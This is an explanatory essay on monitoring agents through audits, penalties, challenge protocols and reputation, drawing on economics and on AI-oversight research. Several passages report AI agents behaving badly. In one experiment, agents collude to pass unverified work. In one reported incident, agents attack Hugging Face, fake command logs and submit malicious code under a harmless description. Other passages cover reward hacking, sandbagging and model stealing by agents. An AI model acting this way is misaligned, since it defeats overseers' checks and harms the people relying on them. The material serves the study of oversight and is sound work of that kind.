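Language models can collude without being bribed. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2026), two AI agents checked each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that collusion appeared in 94% of their runs, across ten models, and uses the same set-up to study what happens after collusion has formed.

In each round, both agents test a piece of code and then accept or reject the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only after seeing the other's complete log. But the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, and the agents can exchange messages only twice, with 200 characters per message, so an agent that follows the rules must always reject. The agents earn 10 points for each correct verdict on whether the work was sound, so accepting usually earns more points. Cahyono counts a round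 as collusive if both agents accept.

Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models at the point where a pair of agents had colluded twice, then resumed each history under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted in the following rounds.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
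| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each violation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agents needed the reward to start colluding, but their memory was enough to sustain the collusion after the reward ended. Unexplained penalties had no significant effect. Idowu and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which penalties nearly eliminated collusion between pricing programs, but those programs adjusted their behaviour directly in response to their rewards. For the language models, the penalty appeared only as a lower score in their written record, and they had to infer the reason for it.

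Cahyono also tested staff rotation by replacing one member of each pair with a fresh agent. Once the reward had stopped, the newcomers never accepted unverified work, so the pairs stopped colluding. But the agents that stayed still accepted it in 73%, 99% and 56% of their verdicts, in the order of the table.

Collusion often returned if the reward continued. It re-formed within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five rounds, even when both agents were fresh. Collusion also re-formed in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different developer's model.

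Making the rule possible to follow did work. Cahyono told the agents they could now send complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty. Colluding agents from the first two models accepted none of the 45 faulty pieces they checked, and those from the third accepted 2.

This result also suggests that "collusion" may be a strong word for what the agents were doing. They had learned to accept a summary when they could not get anything better, and they stopped accepting summaries as soon as they could do the job properly. But for a principal who relies on the two agents to check each other, unverified work still gets through, just as it would if they had conspired. The experiment suggests looking for rules that agents cannot follow before looking for ways to punish the agents.

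### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Checkers with no common interest and no contact can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

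Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. This affects the common practice of using one model to grade another. A grader that relies on its own answers will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that such graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones, whose correct answers they could not recognise.

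Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar conclusions using a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. They define similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. Across nine models acting as judges, the scores they gave rose steeply with similarity to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was because better models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges more. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, correlations of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. They also found that models' mistakes became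 more alike as the models became more capable.

It seems natural to respond by choosing a checker from a different family of models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that anyone can download, and found that it helped very little. They call it "false agreement" when two checkers both accept the same false claim. If the checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of false agreement is

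*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

The first term is the overlap one would expect if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers called probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

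Improving checkers' accuracy can reduce false agreement more than increasing their diversity. Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims, but with a correlation of 0.36, both would accept 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 would lower this to 8.2%, while leaving it at 0.36 and reducing each checker's error rate to 15% would lower it to 6.8%. In line with this, Gorbett and colleagues found that probes produced less false agreement than the models' written answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%) only because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were just as correlated.

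A rival can also look more useful than he is when his errors are correlated with the agent's. Suppose the rival in the worked example catches 80% of defects in general, and the agent also catches 80% and delivers only the defects it misses. If their errors were independent, the rival would be worth 5.8 per report to the principal. With a correlation of 0.36, he catches only about 51% of the defects the agent misses, and his value drops to about 4.1, barely more than that of inspecting everything. Testing him on randomly chosen defects would not reveal the problem, so the principal has to test him on defects the agent missed. This matters most when both come from one model, as the two sides in an AI debate often do.

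Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The principal asks both checkers about a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both checkers accept both claims, they must share an error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models agreed to accept in their written answers were false, and this check could establish that at least 11% were.

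The check cannot detect an error if both models consistently get the pair the wrong way round, because their answers then look the same as correct ones. A model trained to be consistent will mostly make errors of this kind. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to identify false agreements from the models' internal activity. On familiar types of claim, it ranked a false agreement above a true one 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On new types of claim, the detectors they tested did so only 64% to 66% of the time.

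## Verification: audits, penalties and challenges

A principal who doubts her checkers can still check some of the work herself. She only needs to do this rarely if the penalty for getting caught cheating is much larger than the possible gain. But she has to keep checking after the agents start to behave, when the checks no longer seem worthwhile.

### How often to check

In the worked example, inspecting a report costs the principal 4. She gains 10 from accepting a sound report and loses 30 from accepting a defective one. Suppose now that reports are defective only when the agent cuts corners, which saves him 3. If she inspects such a report, he loses that gain and pays a fine of 9. When she inspects a random share *p* of reports, cutting corners does not pay as long as

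3(1 − *p*) ≤ 9*p*, which means *p* ≥ 1/4.

Inspecting a quarter of the reports costs her an average of 1 per report. She can accept the rest unread, so each report is worth 9 to her, compared with 6 if she inspected them all. With smaller fines she has to inspect more often:

| Fine | Share of reports to inspect | Average cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 3 |
| 9 | 25% | 1 |
| 27 | 10% | 0.4 |
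| 297 | 1% | 0.04 |

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), which first appeared in 1968, gives the general argument. A person commits an offence if its expected utility is greater than what he could get by using his time and resources in other ways. If the offence brings him *Y*, the probability of conviction is *p* and the punishment is equivalent to losing *f*, its expected utility is

*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*),

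where *U* measures how much he values each amount of money. If he is indifferent to risk, only the product of *p* and *f* matters. A government could then convict half as many offenders and double the fines without any change in the number of offences, and it would spend less on police and courts. Taken to its limit, this means catching almost nobody and imposing enormous fines. The argument is even stronger for people who dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin worries them more than frequent fines that cost the same on average.

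Becker also explains why governments might not go this far. Studies of seven felonies in the United States found that the probability of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment did. In Becker's model, this implies that offenders like risk, which makes a tiny chance of a huge punishment a poor deterrent. Offenders who gave little thought to distant punishments would produce the same pattern. Juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Prisons also need guards and buildings, whereas a fine only transfers money.

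An agent can't pay more than he owns. If he has only 1 to lose, the principal is limited to the first row of the table, whatever penalty the contract sets. Large penalties also raise the amount he would pay a supervisor to keep quiet.

The example assumes that only agents who cut corners deliver defective reports. Suppose instead that 20% of a careful agent's reports are defective, that cutting corners raises this to 60%, and that the principal charges 12 for each defect she finds. Cutting corners now raises the agent's expected charge by only 0.4 × 12*p*, so she has to inspect 62.5% of reports to deter it. Careful agents would pay an average of 1.5 per report for their honest mistakes, and would probably want higher wages to compensate.

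### Checking only bad news

A principal can save more by checking only certain claims. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studies contracts in which one party sees an outcome, such as a firm's earnings, and the other can see it only through a paid audit.

Suppose a business will earn 20, 80, 120 or 180, with equal probability, and an investor wants an average return of 50. If the contract gives her half of the earnings, the owner has a reason to understate them. She has to audit every claim except 180, which the owner has no reason to make falsely.

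She could instead lend him the money for a fixed repayment of 60. If he earns 80 or more, he pays the 60 and she doesn't need to know anything else. If he says he can't pay, she audits him and takes whatever he has. She still gets 50 on average, but she audits one time in four instead of three. If an audit costs her 4, she is left with 49 on average instead of 47.

Townsend proves that the payment must be the same whenever there is no audit, because the owner would otherwise report whichever result cost him least. Under further assumptions, the best contract requires an audit only when results are low. This may help explain why closely held firms often borrow at a fixed rate and let creditors examine their accounts only when they default. It also fits insurance policies that leave small losses to the policyholder, since the insurer then has to investigate only the larger ones.

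In each of these cases, the principal checks the claims that would excuse the agent from paying. A client could treat a builder the same way, accepting work that arrives on time and investigating only when the builder asks for an extension.

Townsend also shows that auditing a random share of low earnings reports can be better than auditing all of them. Suppose the investor can take everything from an owner she catches lying. An owner who earned 80 keeps 20 if he repays the loan. If he claims to have earned only 20, he keeps 60 if she doesn't audit him and nothing if she does. Auditing two thirds of defaults is therefore enough to keep him honest. A lower audit rate is enough for owners who earned more, because they would lose more if she caught them.

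### The commitment problem

These arguments assume that the principal does all the checking she has promised. But if her threat works, every report is sound, and each inspection costs her 4 and finds nothing. She would do better to skip it, and an agent who expects that will cut corners. Townsend's investor has the same problem, since she has no reason to pay for an audit if owners never lie about defaults. Townsend avoids the problem by assuming that the contract binds both sides. For random audits, he also assumes that both sides can trust a machine or urn to draw with the agreed probabilities.

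Game theorists call this an inspection game. Let *c* be the share of reports on which agents cut corners. An inspection saves the principal 30 if the report is defective, so it is worth doing only if 30*c* is at least 4. If *c* is higher than 4/30, she inspects everything and agents stop cutting corners. If *c* is lower, she inspects nothing and more agents start cutting corners. The only equilibrium is at *c* = 4/30, or about 13%. The principal has to inspect a quarter of the reports in this equilibrium, because at any other rate agents would all cut corners or all stop.

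She therefore spends as much on inspections as she would if she could commit herself, but the value of each report falls from 9 to about 4.7. A larger fine does not make her better off. If it rises from 9 to 27, she inspects a tenth of the reports instead of a quarter, but agents still cut corners on 13% of all reports. Cheaper inspections would help. If each one cost her 1, agents would cut corners on about 3% of reports.

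Letting the principal keep the fines would also reduce cheating. Catching an agent would then be worth 39 to her, and the cheating rate would drop to about 10%. But it would give her a reason to invent faults. She might do better to pay an outside inspector in advance to check a quarter of the reports, chosen by a public draw. She could not then save money by cancelling an inspection, and agents could see that the draw had taken place.

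### Checks that wait for a challenge

A principal can also check a result only when somebody disputes it. She then needs a way to settle the dispute with little work, and computer scientists have found one for computations that are too large for her to repeat. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) call it "refereed delegation" in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*. A client gives the same computation to two or more servers, and gets the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest.

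Suppose two companies each run the same million-step program. If they return the same answer, the client accepts it. If not, a referee asks both what the computer's memory contained after step 500,000. If they agree, the dispute is in the second half of the program, and otherwise it is in the first. The referee then asks about the midpoint of the disputed half, and keeps halving the disputed section in this way.

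Each question halves the disputed stretch. After about 20 questions only one step is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The companies agree about the memory before that step and disagree about the memory after it. The referee carries out the step and sees which of them is wrong. Instead of sending the whole memory each time, the companies can send short cryptographic fingerprints of it, which also prevent them from changing their answers later.

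An honest company answers every question correctly, so it wins any dispute, however clever its opponent is. The referee only has to carry out one step, and so needs to understand far less than a judge usually does.

For some types of computation, Canetti and colleagues reduce the whole exchange to a single round. Their guarantee holds however much computing power the servers have, whereas all one-round methods then known for a single server assumed limits on that power. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes Quin, a prototype for Windows programs. Tests on commercial cloud servers showed that the method was practical and efficient for both the servers and the client.

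The method fails if the companies collude or use software with the same bug, because they then return the same wrong answer and nobody disputes it. It also requires work that two parties can repeat exactly and break into small steps, such as running a program, which rules out legal opinions and medical diagnoses. Some designs for debate between AI systems try to narrow disputes about ordinary arguments in a similar way.

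### The verifier's dilemma

*Refereed Delegation of Computation Using Smart Contracts* uses a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, as the referee. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, and computation on it is expensive because many of those computers repeat it. Systems called optimistic rollups therefore process transactions elsewhere and post the results on the blockchain with a compressed record of the transactions.

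The operator of a rollup puts down a deposit. Others can use the posted record to rerun the transactions and challenge a result within a fixed period, often about a week. A successful challenge is called a fraud proof. In some systems the two sides narrow their dispute to one step, as described above, and the blockchain runs only that step. An operator who loses forfeits the deposit, and the challenger may receive part of it.

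Challengers spend money to rerun transactions and earn a reward only if they find fraud. If operators never cheat, nobody gets paid for checking, so people stop checking and operators can cheat safely. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. It is an inspection game in which the challenger's reward takes the place of the principal's loss. If a check costs 4 and the reward is 400, checking pays only when at least 1% of results are fraudulent. If two challengers both check and split the reward, the rate has to reach 2%. A larger reward lowers these rates but never brings them to zero.

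One remedy is to plant errors. If the system's designers insert a false result one time in 50 and pay 200 to a challenger who finds it, a check that costs 4 covers its cost on average, even when no operator cheats. This works only if challengers can't tell planted errors from other results without checking.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested random checks of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the audit system had largely failed. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had been required to send the state regulator a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each factory chose and paid itself.

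The regulator could punish false reports severely, by barring an auditor from the trade and voiding its reports on other factories. But the regulator considered the audits too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them, so auditors faced little risk. They could also win business by being lenient. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking the readings properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably inventing some of the numbers.

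The trial covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the 20% figure but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
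- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these "backchecks". The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at factories under the old system and found that the usual audits were inaccurate. Auditors there reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. The auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance for 29% of readings.

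The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings.

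The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. This is probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an accurate report.

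The trial tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the backchecks. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

The accuracy bonus and the backchecks each seem to have had some effect. Auditors under the new system reported sharply higher pollution levels from the start of the second year, when the bonus began. After engineers backchecked an auditor at a factory under the old system, the auditor's reports on other factories under that system became more accurate, presumably because it realised that checks could happen there too.

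Backchecks also serve much the same purpose as planted errors. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 proposal by Rahman in which the principal changes something at random and checks whether the agent reports it. In Gujarat, planting errors was unnecessary because pollution varies on its own and the engineers could measure it again.

Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and tentatively value the benefits at $7,300. They raised the money for the audits and arranged the backchecks themselves, so the trial did not test whether a regulator would keep paying for checks once auditors became more honest. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the engineers might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

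### Using AI to read the logs of AI agents

The backchecks worked because an engineer could tell whether a reading was right by taking another. Checking an account of what a large group of AI agents has done is much harder. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one attempt. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill set up an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why.

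OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. If each had contained a million words, one person would have needed about 40 years of full-time work to read them all once. The investigators had AI agents read them and pick out passages for people to examine, which used about $400,000 of computing credits. METR believes the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without this help.

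METR gives the AI readers' mistakes as one reason to doubt their output. The investigators did not notice some of these mistakes for some time. One reader missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI readers' summaries could also be too charitable. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

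Finally, the readers might have lied. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. There, it had cooperated with other agents in conduct it knew to be unwanted. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that they did not believe the AI had deceived them, though they could not confirm it.

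About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, because agents had found a way to run one command while the log showed another. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful fakes would have been harder to find.

The investigators tried to spot-check the AI readers' work, much as the engineers in Gujarat checked the auditors. But the AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators often needed a lot of context to understand a single message, so each check was slow and did not always settle the question.

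It is also unclear what would replace a fine for a model. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that misreports, but nobody knows whether the prospect of either would deter a model as losing money deters an auditor. Without that deterrent, checking a quarter of the work corrects the errors in that quarter but does little to reduce errors in the rest.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how well AI models detect misbehaviour in logs that people had already labelled. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of logs without misbehaviour, the best models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on a task to get a better score. They caught about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

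Even at these rates, most alarms can be false when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 logs contain sandbagging. The model would catch 80 and miss 20, but it would also flag 495 innocent logs, so about one alarm in seven would be real. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not seem feasible where an overseer must catch nearly every case. Even the estimate depends on knowing the false-alarm rate precisely. If it were 6% instead of 5%, there would be 99 more false alarms, more than the 80 real cases the model caught.

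## Reputation as a substitute for monitoring

Fines do little to deter an agent who cannot pay them. But if he hopes to keep working, he still has future business to lose, and the prospect of losing it can keep him honest even when no court would enforce his promises.

### How much future business it takes

Suppose an agent does one deal per period and earns a profit of *m* from each honest one. He can cheat on a deal for an extra gain of *g*, but with probability *d*, customers find out and never hire him again. Let *D* be what a dollar earned next period is worth to him now. It is less than 1 because he would rather have money sooner and because the business might end before then.

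If he stays honest, his future deals are worth *Dm* + *D*²*m* + … = *Dm*/(1 − *D*). Cheating loses them with probability *d*, so honesty pays if

*g* ≤ *dDm*/(1 − *D*), which means *D* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *dm*).

If cheating gains him 3 and each honest deal earns him 1, the figures are:

| Chance that customers detect cheating | Lowest *D* at which honesty pays | Future business he must have to lose |
|---|---|---|
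| 100% | 0.75 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.86 | 6 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 30 |

Reputation therefore still works only if someone detects faults, though it can reduce the amount of checking. In the earlier example of random inspections, the agent saved 3 by cutting corners, and a principal who could fine him only 1 had to inspect 75% of his reports. If *D* is 0.95, his future business is worth 19, and the threat of losing it would deter him without a fine if she inspected about 16%. But she has to pay him enough to make a profit of 1 on each report, which costs her more than the inspections do.

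### Paying a premium for quality

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) ask whether the threat of losing customers could guarantee quality if courts enforced no promises. They assume that when a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and stops trusting it.

Even this is not enough in a perfectly competitive market. Competition pushes the price down to cost, so *m* is zero and a seller has nothing to lose by cheating. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for any quality they can't check before buying. Promises are credible only if the price includes a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earn high wages because customers trust them with precious metals.

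The price premium attracts new firms, but they can't win customers by charging less, because customers would take a low price as a sign of cheating. Firms compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending uses up the extra profit and serves as collateral. Customers can take heavy advertising as a good sign even when it contains no information about the product, because the firm can earn the money back only by keeping them.

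A firm that cheats may also sell as much as possible before buyers find out. At an interest rate of 5%, a high enough premium still keeps firms honest as long as a cheating firm could not increase its output more than 20-fold. Few factories could do that, but a seller of software or online services might.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, works out how prices have to rise with quality. In an earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), the price of an item of quality *q* is

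*p*(*q*) = *c*(*q*) + *r*[*c*(*q*) − *c*(*q*₀)],

where *c* is the cost of production, *q*₀ is the lowest quality that anyone may sell and *r* is the interest rate per period. Suppose a good item costs 10 to make, the worst legal one costs 4 and the interest rate is 5%. A cheat saves 6, so the premium has to be 0.30, because 0.30 per period for ever is worth 6. This is the same condition as before, which can also be written as *m* ≥ *rg*/*d*.

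The premium depends heavily on how quickly and reliably customers learn about quality:

| Situation | Premium |
|---|---|
| Customers always notice by the next purchase, one period later | 0.30 |
| Customers notice one time in ten | 3.00 |
| Customers buy only once every five periods | 1.66 |
| The law raises the minimum, so the worst item costs 7 to make | 0.15 |

A minimum standard makes reputation cheaper to sustain because sellers can save less by cheating. It also removes the cheapest products, which some customers would have preferred.

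Reputation is an imperfect guarantee because it rewards good work only after a delay. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), Shapiro finds that sellers who choose their quality only once set it lower than they would if customers could see it.

### Reputation as evidence about the agent

In these models, customers assume that any agent would cheat if it paid, and a clean record matters only because a bad one drives customers away. But a record can also be evidence of how able or honest an agent is.

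Bengt Holmström's model of "career concerns" describes a manager whose ability nobody knows yet, including the manager herself. Employers judge her ability by her results and pay her accordingly, so she works hard to look able. They expect this and allow for it, so they don't overestimate her. But if she slacked, they would mistake her poor results for a lack of ability.

This incentive fades as her record gets longer. Suppose employers give their first impression of her the same weight as one year's results. A one-unit improvement in her results then raises their estimate of her ability by half a unit in the first year, but by only an eleventh of a unit in the tenth. Diamond (1989), in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, likewise notes that an action reveals most when there is little earlier evidence, which encourages people to work hard for a good start. A principal who relies on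 career concerns should therefore expect them to motivate a well-established agent less.

Diamond (1991), in *Monitoring and Reputation*, considers which borrowers need monitoring. A company can borrow from a bank, which monitors it, or issue bonds to investors who don't. In the model, companies with high credit ratings can usually issue bonds, while those with middling ratings rely on banks. Monitoring does not improve the behaviour of the lowest-rated companies in the model. It only screens out some of those that misbehave, which may not be worth the cost.

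When interest rates are high or future profits look poor, some higher-rated companies also turn to banks. This fits the condition for honest trade, since high interest rates lower *D* and poor prospects lower *m*. A principal who stopped monitoring an agent because of its good record may therefore need to resume when the agent's prospects worsen, even if the record is still clean.

### The last deal

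If everyone knows which deal will be the agent's last, no premium can keep him honest in it, because he has no later business to lose. Customers expect this and pay only for the minimum quality in that deal. He then has nothing to lose by cheating in the deal before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, back to the first.

Klein and Leffler point out that this argument requires a known final date. A premium can still work if customers know only that the business will end at some point. With an interest rate of 5% and an 80% chance each period that the business continues, *D* is 0.8/1.05, or 0.76. In the example where cheating gains 3, that value is just high enough to keep the agent honest if customers always detect cheating. If the chance of continuing drops to 75%, *D* is 0.71 and he cheats.

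### New names and false ratings

Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheat cannot return under a new name, but doing so in an online market may take only a few minutes. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If customers can't tell a returning cheat from an honest beginner, they can protect themselves by distrusting all newcomers until those newcomers have earned a good record.

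In Shapiro's model, customers' distrust of new firms removes the gain from cheating. A new firm has to sell its first item at 4, the price of the worst quality, even though a good item costs 10 to make. Suppose an established firm cheats on quality, saves 6 and comes back under a new name. It then gets 4 for an item it could have sold for 10.30. That loss of 6.30 comes one period later, so at 5% interest it is worth 6 now, which cancels the saving. But if customers paid newcomers 8 from the start, the firm would lose only 2.30 by changing its name, and it could profit by cheating again and again.

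Honest newcomers face the same disadvantage as returning cheats, which may put off people who plan to make only a few sales. As alternatives, Friedman and Resnick consider charging entry fees or issuing identifiers that each person can get only once.

Customers often rely on ratings to learn who has cheated, but sellers can distort ratings by buying fake reviews or running several accounts that praise each other. If a seller could get half of his bad ratings removed, the lowest *D* that keeps him honest would rise from 0.75 to 0.86, just as if customers had detected half as much cheating.

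A seller can also earn genuine ratings on cheap items and then cheat on an expensive one. If a typical sale earns him 1 and a single fraud would gain him 30, *D* has to be at least 0.97 to deter him, even if customers always find out. The buyer of the expensive item could not see this risk from a rating that counts every sale equally.

### When a good agent acts badly to look good

Concern for reputation can also make an honest agent useless. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki show this in *Bad Reputation* (2003) with the example of a car mechanic. Suppose half of all cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up. An honest mechanic wants to do whatever the car needs, while a dishonest one always replaces the engine. Customers can see which jobs a mechanic has done but not which jobs the cars needed.

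Suppose customers initially see a 10% chance that a mechanic is dishonest. That rises to 18% after he replaces one engine, 31% after two replacements in a row, and 47% after three. A single tune-up would prove him honest, because dishonest mechanics never do one.

Now suppose customers stay away once the probability that the mechanic is dishonest exceeds 40%. After two replacements, an honest mechanic who values his future business enough will give the third car a tune-up, even if it needs an engine. The third customer foresees this and stays away, because she expects a tune-up from an honest mechanic and a new engine from a dishonest one, whatever is wrong with her car.

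The mechanic now loses his business after two replacements, so he will refuse to do the second. The second customer therefore stays away too, and then so does the first. Nobody visits the mechanic, although he is 90% likely to be honest and would rather do the right repair. Ely and Välimäki also found that customers who deal with the same mechanic long term can avoid this outcome.

The problem can arise wherever the right action looks like what a bad agent would do. A surgeon might turn away the sickest patients if people judge her by how many of her patients die. Monitoring her results more closely would not help unless it also showed how ill the patients were.

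### Evidence from eBay

eBay, the online auction site, has given economists a chance to measure what a good record is worth. In a 2006 experiment by Paul Resnick and colleagues, an established dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his usual name, by 8.1% of the selling price. The same person was selling similar goods each time, so the difference reflects the value of the record itself.

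In a second part of the experiment, one or two bad ratings did not affect what buyers would pay a new seller. Perhaps buyers already distrusted newcomers. The experiment involved only one dealer selling cheap collectibles, so the premium could be quite different for a laptop or a used car.

Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu (2010) studied the histories of eBay sellers and found that bad ratings hurt established sellers. A seller's weekly sales were growing by 5% before the first bad rating and shrank by 8% after it. Further bad ratings arrived 25% faster but did less damage. One explanation is that sellers took less care once they had less of a reputation to protect. However, a seller whose service was getting worse would probably have lost customers even without ratings.

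Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and sellers received more bad ratings than usual just before they left. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) puts this increase at 44%. The last-deal argument predicts such an increase, but sellers who are about to give up may also just become careless. Lei and colleagues also cite Hui and others (2016), who found that buyer protection enforced from outside can improve on reputation alone.

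### AI agents that can discard an identity

AI agents have begun to sell services and handle payments, often under identities that their owners can easily replace. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in 2025, gives agents a registered identity to which customers can attach ratings. It does not tie that identity to an accountable person or company.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its rating improves and its record gets longer. The agent can earn a fee on this business, or steal part of the money customers have entrusted to it and start again with almost no record. A better reputation therefore increases both the future fees the agent would lose by stealing and the amount it could steal.

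In the baseline figures, the agent earns 0.06 on each unit of business it handles honestly. It could steal 0.70 of each unit, and starting again costs 0.05. Suppose *D* is 0.9 and reputation changes very slowly. An agent that handles 0.2 units per period can expect a total of 0.12 from honest fees, or about 0.10 from stealing and starting again. If its reputation grows until it handles a full unit, it can expect 0.60 from honest fees, or about 0.66 from stealing and starting again. The agent therefore stays honest until it handles more than about 0.45 units per period, and then it steals.

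A more patient agent would not do this. If *D* is 0.95, the fees on a full unit are worth 1.20, well above what it could steal. In general, a better reputation makes stealing more tempting if the share the agent can steal is worth more than all its present and future fees on the same business.

Gatta and colleagues consider stakes as a remedy. The agent locks up money in proportion to the business it handles and loses that money if it cheats. With *D* at 0.9 and a locking cost of 3% per period, their formulas imply that a stake of about 8% of the business is enough to keep the agent honest, whatever the size of the business.

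Stakes also burden honest agents, because the money they put up could have earned a return elsewhere. This makes growth less profitable, so they put less effort into improving their ratings. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that deters cheating. A platform could also lower the burden by paying interest on the stakes.

When Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically, cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations if a cheat had to start again with no record than if it kept its long record with a lower rating. A platform that catches an agent stealing should therefore cancel that agent's record.

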